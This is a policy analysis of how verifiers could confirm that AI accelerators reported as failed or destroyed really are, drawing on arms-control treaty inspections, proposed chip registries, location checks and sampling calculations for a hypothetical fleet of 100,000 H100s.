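The INF inspectors dealt with a small number of missiles, which were rarely lost by accident. The two countries destroyed about 900 missiles a year. At the replacement rate on the Delta supercomputer, two fleets of 100,000 GPUs each would produce the same number of claimed failures, and ten million GPUs would produce about 45,000 a year. Harahan reports early estimates of up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year for the US inspection agency. Those estimates also covered escorts and factory monitoring, and a GPU module is far easier to destroy than a missile. Even so, inspectors could not attend tens of thousands of separate destructions a year.

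Frequent failures also make false reports easier to hide. If either country had reported ten missiles lost in accidents in one year, the other would have wanted to know why. A fleet with an expected 450 GPU failures a year could have 430 one year and 470 the next by chance, so ten false reports would not stand out.

Missiles were also hard to hide. Lajoie could send inspectors only to the declared sites, and he regarded satellites and other national intelligence as far more important for monitoring the rest of the country. Satellites that might photograph an SS-20 on its launcher cannot see an H100 in a server room.

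Monitoring new production was difficult even for missiles. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled SS-20s, still made another missile, the SS-25, whose second stage was within six inches of the SS-20's in size. Thirty American inspectors therefore lived at the plant and checked what left it. In March 1990, after a dispute over a new American X-ray system, Soviet officials sent missile railcars out without letting the inspectors scan them. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and the system was working by the end of the month. NVIDIA, by contrast, can lawfully keep selling H100s, so a verifier at the factory gate would need to record each chip rather than look for a banned type.

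That protest worked between governments that each had inspectors in the other's country. A private data center has no such stake in the inspections. A law, license condition or contract would have to oblige it to admit inspectors and penalize refusal.

The inspections were also time-limited. They ended in May 2001, and The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty vulnerable to violation. Russia later developed a new missile that the United States said broke the treaty, and the United States withdrew in August 2019, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This dispute does not discredit the elimination procedures, because it did not involve a missile that inspectors had recorded as destroyed.

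Two of the treaty's practices could work for accelerators without an inspector at every destruction. A verifier can identify each accelerator before its owner destroys it, recording its serial number as well as its model. Owners can report failures within 48 hours. The 48 hours should probably start when an accelerator fails the operator's health check, not when it first stops responding.

The owner can also keep the remains for inspection. The protocol required the demolished foundations of some missile shelters to stay visible to satellites for six months, or until inspectors had visited. An owner could similarly hold dead GPU modules until a verifier had examined them or an agreed period had passed. Dead modules take up little space, so several months' worth could wait for one scheduled visit. Inspectors under the treaty also covered many items per visit. The United States sent 129 teams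 to watch the destruction of some 6,000 Soviet missiles, launchers and other items, or about 47 per team.

If even that took too many inspectors, they could attend a random tenth of the batches, provided the owner committed to a list of serial numbers before learning which batches had been chosen. Inspectors would then have a 10% chance of attending any one faked batch, and about an 88% chance of attending at least one if the owner faked 20.

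## Proposals to register AI chips from factory to destruction

An owner's list of serial numbers is useful to a verifier only if there is another list to compare it with. A chip registry would provide one by recording each identified chip's current owner, location and status. Researchers have proposed registries since 2023, mainly to catch smugglers or to enforce limits on AI training, but none of those described here exists yet.

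Most of the proposals explain how a chip enters the registry in more detail than how it leaves. How a chip leaves matters because verifiers would usually pick chips for inspection at random. If they exclude chips marked as destroyed, an owner can avoid inspection of a diverted chip by reporting it destroyed.

### Shavit's directory of owners

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could check that nobody has secretly trained a large AI model. Each chip would save occasional traces of its work, and inspectors would read these traces from a random sample of an owner's chips. To draw that sample, they would need a directory of who owns which chip. Shavit would start the directory at the factories, because fewer than two dozen worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. The directory would list each finished chip's unique ID beside its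 owner's name.

The directory would need updating whenever a chip was sold or damaged, and random inspections would check that its entries were accurate. In a footnote, Shavit adds that if one owner's chips are lost or "destroyed beyond recognition" in large numbers, an investigation could examine whether the owner is lying. He calls this a rare scenario and does not say how many chips would count as a large number.

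The threshold would have to be well above the 450 or so chips that an honest owner of 100,000 might replace in a year, so an owner could divert a few dozen chips a year without reaching it. The rule would work better against an owner who shredded chips to destroy evidence. By Shavit's estimate, one projected future training run would use about 4,000 H100s for a year. To destroy all evidence of that run, its owner would have to report thousands of dead chips.

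Shavit suggests saving a chip's traces either in memory on the chip or on a central server that the verifier trusts. Traces saved only on the chip may be lost when it fails, whereas a server would keep a record of when the chip last worked. Even with a server, a verifier would be slow to notice a failure. In Shavit's worked example, chips save traces at random times, on average once every ten days. At that rate, about 5% of healthy chips would save nothing in a given 30 days, which is 5,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000.

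An inspector would compare the chip's serial number with the directory, read the saved traces and look for physical tampering. The inspector may not be able to read the traces if the chip is dead, and comparing serial numbers works only if the number stays with the silicon. Shavit writes that serial numbers are often burned into chips and can be read both digitally and by eye, but an H100's printed number is on the board's label.

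Shavit treats an owner's refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would. But an owner who says that the chip chosen for inspection has already been destroyed is not refusing to cooperate, and the verifier still needs a way to check that claim.

### Random checks from factory to shredder

Fist and Grunewald proposed a registry in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), owners would have to report possessing, transferring and decommissioning chips. A decommissioning report would record the owner's claim that a chip was permanently out of use before anyone asked about it.

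Inspectors would then check entries at random. ChinaTalk's *how to enforce the chip ban* estimates that with 5,000 inspections a year, BIS could be more than 90% confident that nobody was smuggling enough chips to China for a supercomputer. That is about five times the number of end-use checks BIS made for all products in 2018. The estimate concerns thousands of chips running for weeks, so it offers no assurance about a single chip. It also assumes that smuggled chips are still in the pool that inspectors sample from. An owner who sold 3,000 chips over several years and reported each as decommissioned could have removed the entries that would expose the sales from that pool.

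*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, proposes following random samples of chips from manufacture to "end-of-life destruction" to make sure that nobody has assembled large numbers of them in an undeclared data center. It suggests inspections, perhaps with video cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers.

Including destruction in the chain closes part of the gap, but only if the verifier selects a sample of destructions to watch before they happen. Once a chip has been shredded, inspectors can no longer examine it and can check only its records. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests gathering other evidence by collecting tips and giving inspectors broad authority to interview people. After a module was destroyed, inspectors could still question the technician who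 removed it and the driver who collected it.

Other proposals focus on ownership. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that chip producers, sellers and resellers report transfers, and that each chip be given a physical identifier during production. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a central database of serial numbers, owners, locations, declared uses and transfers. A database with only those fields would still list a shredded chip under its last owner.

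*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the latest holder in the chain of custody responsible for a diverted chip. If the same rule applied to chips reported as failed or destroyed, a chip would stay on its owner's account until a vendor, recycler or inspector confirmed receiving it, which would give the owner a reason to get a proper receipt. Honest owners also lose paperwork, so the penalty for a few unexplained chips would have to be modest.

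### A draft treaty that counts broken chips as working

The most explicit proposed rules on dead chips come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

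The treaty would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have to move these clusters into declared facilities within 120 days. It would also have to give a new technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days.

Under Article V, broken, defective and surplus chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the technical body has arranged certification of their destruction. Destroying a chip requires oversight and a method the body has approved. Selling or salvaging parts from these chips requires the body's express permission. An owner therefore could not remove a chip from the register by declaring it dead, much as a faulty SS-20 missile stayed on the INF Treaty's count until it was destroyed. The salvage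 restriction also addresses the transfer of a die to another board. The draft leaves the approved methods to an annex, so it doesn't specify whether the die must be broken.

Because broken chips would count as working ones, a repair shop with 17 dead H100s on its shelves would appear to hold a covered cluster and would have to keep them in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues also want governments to monitor the chip repair sector as part of their work against black markets. They suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored facility. Governments would have to offer more than repair shops would, and a token payment would attract few sellers in China, where A100s are worth several times the cost of a repair.

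Storing failed chips is easier than proving that they no longer work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking equipment, so chips stacked on a table are plainly not operating. An inspector can see this even if some of the chips could still work. The treaty could therefore allow a long wait before destruction, provided that someone watches the stored chips.

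The draft's rules would suit ordinary repairs less well. Countries would have to give 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer and wait for approval. An owner who waited for a replacement before starting this process would miss NVIDIA's ten-day deadline for returning the faulty part. At Delta's replacement rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would also require more than one notice a day. The technical body could solve this by approving returns to known vendors in advance.

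Article V contains no separate procedure for chips destroyed by fire or flood. Read literally, it would keep them on the register as working chips, because nobody oversaw their destruction. A rule like the INF Treaty's for accidental losses would cover such cases.

### When BIS asks for a chip that is gone

Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which would test a central registry. BIS would draw serial numbers from the registry and give each chip's owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a US embassy or another official site. The short deadline would make it hard for an owner to bring the chip back from another country first. BIS could also require a carrier such as FedEx or DHL, which would make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else.

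Staff at the site would check the chip against BIS's records and return it. BIS could lend the owner a reserve chip in the meantime to limit disruption. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion. A chip that came late, showed signs of tampering or never arrived would trigger an investigation or an on-site audit.

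Suppose BIS asks for an H100 and the owner replies that a recycler shredded it in March. The proposal has no specific rule for this. BIS would presumably treat the reply as a failure to return the chip, but auditors can't learn much by visiting the site to look for a chip the owner says is gone. Any owner could explain a missing chip this way if BIS accepted the answer without evidence, but honest owners would fail some requests every year if BIS never accepted it.

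BIS could first ask when the owner reported the chip dead. A report filed before BIS drew the serial number is more credible than one sent with the owner's reply, because the owner did not yet know which chips BIS would choose. The owner could still have filed a false report months earlier, so BIS would also need evidence from someone else.

| Owner's answer | What BIS could ask for | How the evidence could mislead |
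|---|---|---|
| The chip is broken, and here it is | The module | Its label may come from another board |
| It went back to the vendor | The receiving record, sent directly by the vendor | Staff may have scanned only the RMA number |
| A recycler shredded it | An earlier registry entry and the recycler's scan of the label | Someone may have removed the die first |
| Another company bought it | The buyer's confirmation and a new registry entry | The buyer may be a shell company |
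| A fire destroyed it | A prompt report and access to the site | The debris may not identify the chip |

The first answer is the easiest to test. BIS could therefore leave the serial numbers of dead modules in the draw and require owners to keep those modules for a set period. Sending in a dead chip would disrupt the owner's work less than sending in a working one, and BIS wouldn't have to lend a replacement. How many dead chips BIS should request depends on the fleet's size and how many false claims BIS wants to catch.

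### Location checks and chips that stop responding

Other proposals would check a chip's location without moving it. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, requests attestation from the chip and times the response. Since light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip must be no more than 1,500 km away. Several landmarks can narrow the area further.

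Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. They report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s. They also say an owner could obscure a chip's location by routing traffic along a longer path, or make the chip appear to be somewhere else by using very fast private lines. An attacker who controlled a landmark could falsify its measurements.

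According to Avellar and Grunewald, NVIDIA has confirmed that it is developing software of this kind, which would use delays in communication with its own servers and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. NVIDIA titled its announcement "Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management", presenting the software as an optional tool for customers to manage their machines. Because it is optional, the owner of a diverted chip would presumably not use it.

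The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require location checks, says NVIDIA agrees that it can do them in software. This is the group's account of NVIDIA's position, and NVIDIA could accept that the checks are feasible without wanting a law that requires them. The group adds that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, so reporting their location would not be a large technical step.

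The bill it supports, the Chip Security Act, would direct the US Commerce Department to require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* dates the decision to send it to the full House to March 26. In April, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress, and Avellar and Grunewald's report, first published in August 2026, also described it as under consideration. The bill does not specify a verification method, but calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law.

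Even a compulsory check would confirm only that a working, connected chip is roughly where it should be. If a chip in Singapore responds every week until March and then stops, BIS knows it was working in Singapore in March. It may have failed the next day, or someone may have unplugged it and shipped it elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald outline a version in which BIS would ask exporters or owners to start each check, so a missing response might also mean that nobody had started one.

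*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that if many chips went offline at once, this would alert the authorities. That is probably right for a sudden loss of thousands, but an owner who disconnected ten chips a month and reported each as a hardware failure would not alert them. The location record is still of some use for these chips because it shows when and roughly where each one last worked. The verifier can compare this with the date of the failure report and the address on the recycler's receipt.

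A more ambitious design would make it much less useful to falsely report a chip as dead. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that slow themselves down unless they regularly receive a digitally signed confirmation that their owner is complying with the rules. If an owner declared a chip dead, the verifier could stop sending confirmations for it. A chip that still worked would soon be of little use to whoever had it, so the verifier would no longer need to find out whether it had really died.

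Today's chips are not secure enough to enforce the slowdown reliably. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies. If someone disabled the slowdown, a chip listed as dead could run indefinitely. The confirmations would also give whoever issued them the power to cripple a rival's data centers, though the system could require several parties to approve such a step. Scher and colleagues think reliable controls built into chips are probably two to five years away, and that manufacturing or retrofitting chips would then take more time.

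### Objections to registries

The cost of a registry depends mostly on physical inspections. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that managing the registry itself would cost little. For a world with ten million AI chips, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 a year to detect a large forbidden training run. If each inspector examines 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

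This estimate does not include a separate check of every chip claimed to be dead. Checking the roughly 45,000 claims expected each year from ten million chips would take another 45 inspectors working at the same speed, and probably more, since dead chips are harder to examine. The total staff would still be manageable for an international agency, though not for BIS as it is now.

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes using private auditors to address the concern about BIS's staffing. Importers of certain goods would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor, so the government would not need to employ all the inspectors itself. The importer would be paying the company that checks its claims, as an owner does when it hires a recycler. BIS would oversee the auditors, and the value of their reports would depend on how strict that oversight was.

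Commercial secrecy is a harder problem. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information. Shavit suggests that owners who do not want inspectors in their data centers could remove the storage drives and send the chosen chips to a neutral site. A dead GPU is less of a risk than a running server, although some customers already pay to keep failed parts.

A registry that included failures would also show how many chips a company has and how often they break, which its competitors would like to know. The verifier could keep these details confidential. Avellar and Grunewald say the US government already withholds electronic export filings from the public for commercial and national-security reasons.

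Chips already sold are the largest gap in registration. Shavit wrote in 2023 that buyers had hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible for governments to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a census based on chip makers' records, after which owners might return some chips for retrofitting.

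Such a census would immediately have to deal with missing chips that owners say have failed. At Delta's replacement rate, a company that bought 100,000 GPUs three years earlier would already have replaced about 1,350 of them. The chip maker's records would list all 100,000, and the company might have no evidence of what happened to the missing ones. A verifier could accept these older losses once, as a separate category, and apply stricter rules from then on. But an owner who expected a census could sell working chips beforehand and report them as older losses.

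Resale in many countries makes any registry harder to keep accurate. NVIDIA sells some chips directly, but others pass through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think it is infeasible to track every chip through this network. Under US rules, NVIDIA and the server makers are generally not responsible for what later buyers do unless they know that a reseller plans to divert the chips. Investigators would also need foreign companies' records, and probably help from those companies' governments. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore limit checks of export documents to direct sales by US companies and their subsidiaries.

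Shavit is more optimistic because data-center operators buy most AI chips and are well equipped to report transfers. This argument is good for new chips but weaker for old and broken ones, which operators sell to recyclers, parts dealers and repair shops that may keep few records.

Proposals usually address privacy concerns by exempting individuals. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests tracking only certain chips, or only large quantities, where individuals have less of a privacy interest. Shavit would exempt consumer devices and perhaps the few data-center chips that individuals buy, and Baker and colleagues would consider exempting small users. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says location checks can protect privacy without enabling government surveillance.

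These exemptions are reasonable, since a hobbyist with two H100s is no threat to an arms agreement. But an owner could falsely report chips destroyed and then sell them to exempt buyers. For example, a company could sell 200 chips in pairs to 100 small buyers, none of whom would have to register them. The registry could close this gap without tracking the buyers by letting anyone look up a serial number before a purchase and see whether the chip's last owner had declared it destroyed.

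## Matching missing logs to dead chips in one fleet

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and sends a verifier a usage log for each one. At the Delta supercomputer's failure rate, 450 of the chips stop logging for good in a year. The company says that 300 went back to the vendor, 60 are in locked storage and a recycler shredded 80, but it can't account for the other 10.

The example is easier than a real case would be, because the verifier gets more help than any existing scheme provides. Before the year began, the verifier copied the owner's inventory, which links each chip's UUID to the serial numbers of its board, baseboard and server. The vendor and the recycler also answer the verifier's questions directly.

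### Separating dead chips from interruptions

The 450 chips in the example that never come back are hard to identify from missing logs because there are many more gaps than lost chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of model training on 504 GPUs, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. That is about 17,500 failures a year, or 39 for each of the 450 chips.

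As on Delta, many of these failures leave the hardware usable. *Leto* (2026), a paper on resuming interrupted training, cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. It also cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes could resolve 73% of failures. *Leto* calls the remaining failures "fatal", but some need only a hardware reset, so a verifier shouldn't take the word literally.

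Taking a chip out of service doesn't prove that it is dead either. In the 504-GPU study, operators removed servers because of confirmed faults, poor performance or caution, so the number of servers removed did not match the number of defects. The verifier should therefore list a chip as silent when its log stops, and as a claimed death only when the owner reports that it has died.

### From the last log to an outside record

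One of the 300 returned chips last logged at 02:10 on March 14, under a UUID ending in 7c41. The verifier would trace it as follows:

1. Find the UUID in the last log entry. A log that gives only the chip's position needs an inventory from the same date to identify the chip.
2. Look up the UUID in the copied inventory. It belongs to a board with a serial number ending in 4471, in socket 5 of a particular baseboard and server.
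3. Check the other seven chips on that baseboard. If they still log from the same server, one module left. If all eight stopped, the whole baseboard may have gone back, and the verifier needs to trace eight chips.
4. Search for the board's serial number in the records of the vendor, the recycler or an earlier inspector.
5. Put the dates in order. If the vendor received the board on March 10, either its record is wrong or the chip that logged on March 14 was a different one.

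The technician's removal note can help with the second and third steps if everyone uses the same numbering. In Lenovo's eight-GPU server, the module IDs that nvidia-smi reports match the socket numbers, but the management controller's slot numbers do not.

The verifier should ask the vendor for every serial number the vendor received from this owner during the year, without revealing which 300 the owner listed. The vendor then can't copy the owner's list, and its answer may include some of the 10 unexplained chips. The owner might have returned one of them because another chip on the same baseboard failed.

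The owner's report should contain enough detail to start this search. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, set a useful standard. According to *New START ABA*, an article-by-article analysis of the treaty, each side had five days to report a change in its declared weapons, including the date, the location and the item's unique identifier if it had one.

### What closes or reopens an entry

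Closing an entry means that the verifier stops asking this owner about the chip. The chip itself may still work.

| Owner's account | What closes the entry | What leaves it open | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 returned | The vendor's receipt with the board's serial number, and a test result | A receipt with only the RMA number | The chip logs again, but the vendor has no record of releasing it |
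| 60 in a locked store | Nothing while the owner has the module; an inspector examines and seals it | A label that does not match the inventory | A broken seal or a missing module, which calls for a new examination |
| 80 shredded | The recycler's scan of the label just before shredding, after a check that the GPU package was present | A certificate that lists only weight or servers | The serial number or UUID appears on a working chip |
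| 10 unexplained | A match in the vendor's or recycler's records | An explanation from the owner alone | The same events as for other returned or shredded chips |

A refurbished chip is the easiest to misread because its log can start again under a new owner. Suppose the vendor repairs the chip ending in 7c41 and sells it in September to another company that also reports to the verifier, and the chip's log starts again in October. The vendor's receipt had already closed the first owner's entry, and the vendor's sales record explains the new log, so the new log doesn't show that the first owner lied. The verifier moves the chip to the new owner's account. It would reopen the first owner's entry if the log had resumed before the vendor received the chip, or from a site the vendor had never sent it to.

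If the vendor moved the GPU package to another board during the repair, the verifier would need the vendor's repair record to connect the two entries. If the buyer doesn't send logs to anyone, the first owner's entry stays closed, but the verifier should record the chip as sold, not dead.

The 60 chips in the store could be checked the way nuclear material is inventoried. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* describes the practice at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Staff confirm that a sealed item is present and its seal is intact, and they may select unsealed items for measurement. An inspector who had examined a dead module could seal it so that later inventories could check it the same way.

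Los Alamos also locks its accounting software before a count, so nobody can enter a transaction for the areas involved. A chip verifier needs the same rule. Otherwise, an owner who learned which modules the inspector planned to check could record them as shredded the day before the count.

For the 80 shredded chips, the verifier can check only documents. Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of exported chips through their shipping and receiving papers, but they rate its effectiveness as low because people can forge documents. They expect it to work mainly against owners of low to moderate sophistication, and checking destruction papers probably has the same limitation.

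The 10 unexplained chips should stay on the owner's account as working chips. They are 0.01% of the fleet, and an honest company could easily lose track of that many through poor record-keeping. The verifier should be more concerned if the number grows each year or if all 10 disappeared from one site.

### Drawing 40 chips at random

Matching records shows only whether they agree, so someone still has to examine the chips to find out whether the owner's claims are true. Suppose the vendor has not yet repaired, sold or scrapped any of the 300. With the 60 in the store, 360 chips are available for examination, and the verifier draws 40 of them at random.

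The verifier must choose the 40 chips, because an owner would naturally choose genuine failures. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes that inspectors specify chips by their unique identifiers, in storage facilities as well as data centers, and often visit at short notice.

The chance of drawing at least one false claim is:

**P = 1 − [(N − d)! × (N − n)!] / [N! × (N − d − n)!]**

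N is the number of chips available, d is the number of false claims among them, and n is the number drawn. The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1. The fraction is the chance of drawing no false claims. Wendelberger uses it for nuclear inventories.

If 36 of the 360 claims are false, 324 are true. The first chip drawn has a 324 in 360 chance of having a true claim. The inspector does not put it back, so the second has a 323 in 359 chance, the third 322 in 358, and so on. Multiplying all 40 fractions gives about a 1% chance of missing every false claim, so the chance of drawing at least one is about 99%.

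| False claims among the 360 | Chance that 40 draws include at least one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 342 |
| 4 | 38% | 189 |
| 12 | 76% | 79 |
| 36 | 99% | 28 |

Wendelberger's published table also gives 28 draws for a population of this size with 10% defects. If only four claims were false, the verifier would have to examine more than half the chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

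These results assume that an examination always exposes a false claim. If it did so only half the time, the chance of catching an owner with 36 false claims would fall from 99% to about 88%, and the chance of catching one with four would fall from 38% to about 20%. The detection rate may be lower than half if the owner has put the labels of working H100s on broken ones bought as scrap.

A single draw of 40 chips from all 360 would also examine too few from the owner's store, where a substitution is easier. On average, it would take seven chips from the store and 33 from the vendor. The verifier could instead examine all 60 stored chips, which would take 20 more examinations than the single draw, and then draw a separate sample at the vendor. Los Alamos similarly samples to detect 3% defects in its most sensitive category of material and 10% in its least sensitive.

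The number of claims could be much higher than 450. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing vendor repair. Those rates can't replace the Delta figure, because they aren't specific to GPUs and a repairable failure isn't permanent. With 3,600 chips to sample instead of 360, 40 draws would still have about a 99% chance of finding a false claim if 10% (360 chips) were false, but only a 33% chance if 36 were false. The verifier therefore has to decide how many false claims matter before choosing a sample size.

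### How many hidden chips would matter

The International Atomic Energy Agency faces the same choice with nuclear material. According to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, it judges a sample by the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to supply a "significant quantity" of material. For chips, a comparable quantity would be the number needed for a prohibited training run.

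Shavit calculates that about 314 H100s, running for a year at full theoretical speed, would perform roughly 10²⁵ operations. At the same speed, 36 H100s would need almost nine years to do that work, but they could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in about 100 days.

In practice, both runs would need more chips or more time. Shavit assumes that training can be divided perfectly among the chips and use all their computing power, so that inspectors don't underestimate what a small number of chips can do. Real chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. If they averaged 40% of their theoretical speed, an illustrative figure, the 314 would become 785.

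Training also pauses to save its progress, so that a failure does not destroy all the work. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a range of 12–43% of training time for these pauses. If the 785 chips lost a further 12% of their training time this way, the owner would need about 890 chips to make up for it.

Failures add to the total. Meta trained OPT-175B, an earlier language model, on 992 A100s and had to restart more than 105 times, about once every 14 hours. *ReviveMoE* cites an estimate that failures took up 56% of the actual training time. Newer systems can recover much faster. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on newly introduced accelerators, reports that automation cut the average time to get a failed server back in use from about 56 hours to five, assuming replacements were immediately available. The operators of a secret cluster might not have replacements ready, and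 they couldn't ask the vendor for help without revealing their serial numbers.

A small cluster would at least fail less often. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, 314 H100s would have about one a week. The owner would also need suitable baseboards for the hidden modules, because an H100 module can't run without one. Even 36 modules would require five eight-GPU baseboards.

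*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably be enough because a frontier training run needs so many chips. In the invented fleet, this holds for the chips that inspectors can examine. An owner could collect 315 H100s by making 63 false claims a year for five years. If one year's 63 falsely claimed chips were all among the 360 available for inspection, a random sample of 40 would have less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of missing them all. But if the owner listed all 63 among the 80 shredded chips, the sample would never find one.

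### Holding dead chips before destruction

The verifier cannot sample shredded chips. Even if it examined all 360 available chips, it would learn nothing about the 80 reported as shredded, so the 99% result does not apply to the full 450 claims. An owner who understood this would report every diverted chip as shredded.

A holding period would keep the owner from hiding false claims among the chips it reports as destroyed. The owner would have to keep each dead chip for a fixed time before destroying it, and the verifier could ask to examine it during that time. In the example, the pool would grow from 360 chips to 440. With 36 false claims anywhere in that pool, 40 draws would have a 97% chance of including at least one, and 49 draws would bring the chance back to 99%. The verifier would still be unable to examine the 10 unexplained chips.

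Car dealers already follow rules of this kind for parts replaced under warranty. Maserati's *Storage of Displaced Warranty Parts* requires dealers to tag each part with the car's identification number and the repair order, and to keep it for 30 days after Maserati pays the claim. Maserati can inspect the part during that time and take back the payment if the part is not defective.

The length of the retention period matters in such a rule. Under the Tennessee Motor Vehicle Commission's *Warranty Charges and Sales Incentive Audits*, dealers must normally keep a replaced part for 30 days after submitting the claim, but the manufacturer has 60 days to reject the claim and can review a paid one for another 12 months. The dealer may therefore have thrown away the part before the manufacturer questions the claim. A verifier who copied this rule would have the same problem as with the shredded chips.

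New START matched the two periods more closely. Inspectors had 30 days after notice of an elimination to examine the remains of a solid-fueled missile's first stage. Remains that the owner had not gathered with others for inspection also had to stay in the open, visible to satellites, for 60 days.

Owners have to hold failed chips for longer than the gap between inspections. If inspectors came every three months and the owner held chips for only 30 days, the owner could shred about two-thirds of them before an inspector had a chance to see them. A holding period of 100 days would cover quarterly inspections with about a week to spare. The period should start when the owner reports the failure, so that reporting late doesn't shorten it.

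Returned chips need a different arrangement because NVIDIA wants them back within ten days. The vendor could hold them instead, or release them early after giving the verifier their serial numbers and test results. Early release would avoid delaying repairs for customers who need refurbished parts.

The storage required is small. With a 100-day holding period, the owner would have about 38 chips in storage on an average day if it held only the 140 or so a year that it did not return, and about 123 if it held all 450. Lenovo's *Mechanical specifications* lists an eight-GPU H100 server at 219 × 447 × 942 mm, or 0.092 cubic meters. A module and its heat sink should take up no more than an eighth of that, since the server also holds power supplies, fans and processors. At three times that volume per module, to allow for boxes, shelves and access, 123 modules would need about 4 cubic meters. A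 full year's 450 would need about 16, the size of a small storeroom.

This estimate assumes that technicians can remove a failed module from its baseboard. If they had to store the whole baseboard each time, the 123 failures could take as many as 861 working GPUs out of use, which would cost the owner far more than the storage space.

A data center also has to clear out its stored dead modules. Powersports Business' *A simple way to control your warranty parts* reports that dealers often have parts a year or more old taking up space. It recommends four bins, each big enough for at least a month's parts. A data center could keep each month's dead modules on a separate shelf and release them when their holding period ends.

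The owner could still sell a repairable chip after the inspector had released it. To prevent this, the inspector's numbered seal should stay on the module until it reaches the recycler, who would record the seal number and the serial number together just before shredding. The verifier could then check that the recycler destroyed the module the inspector had examined.
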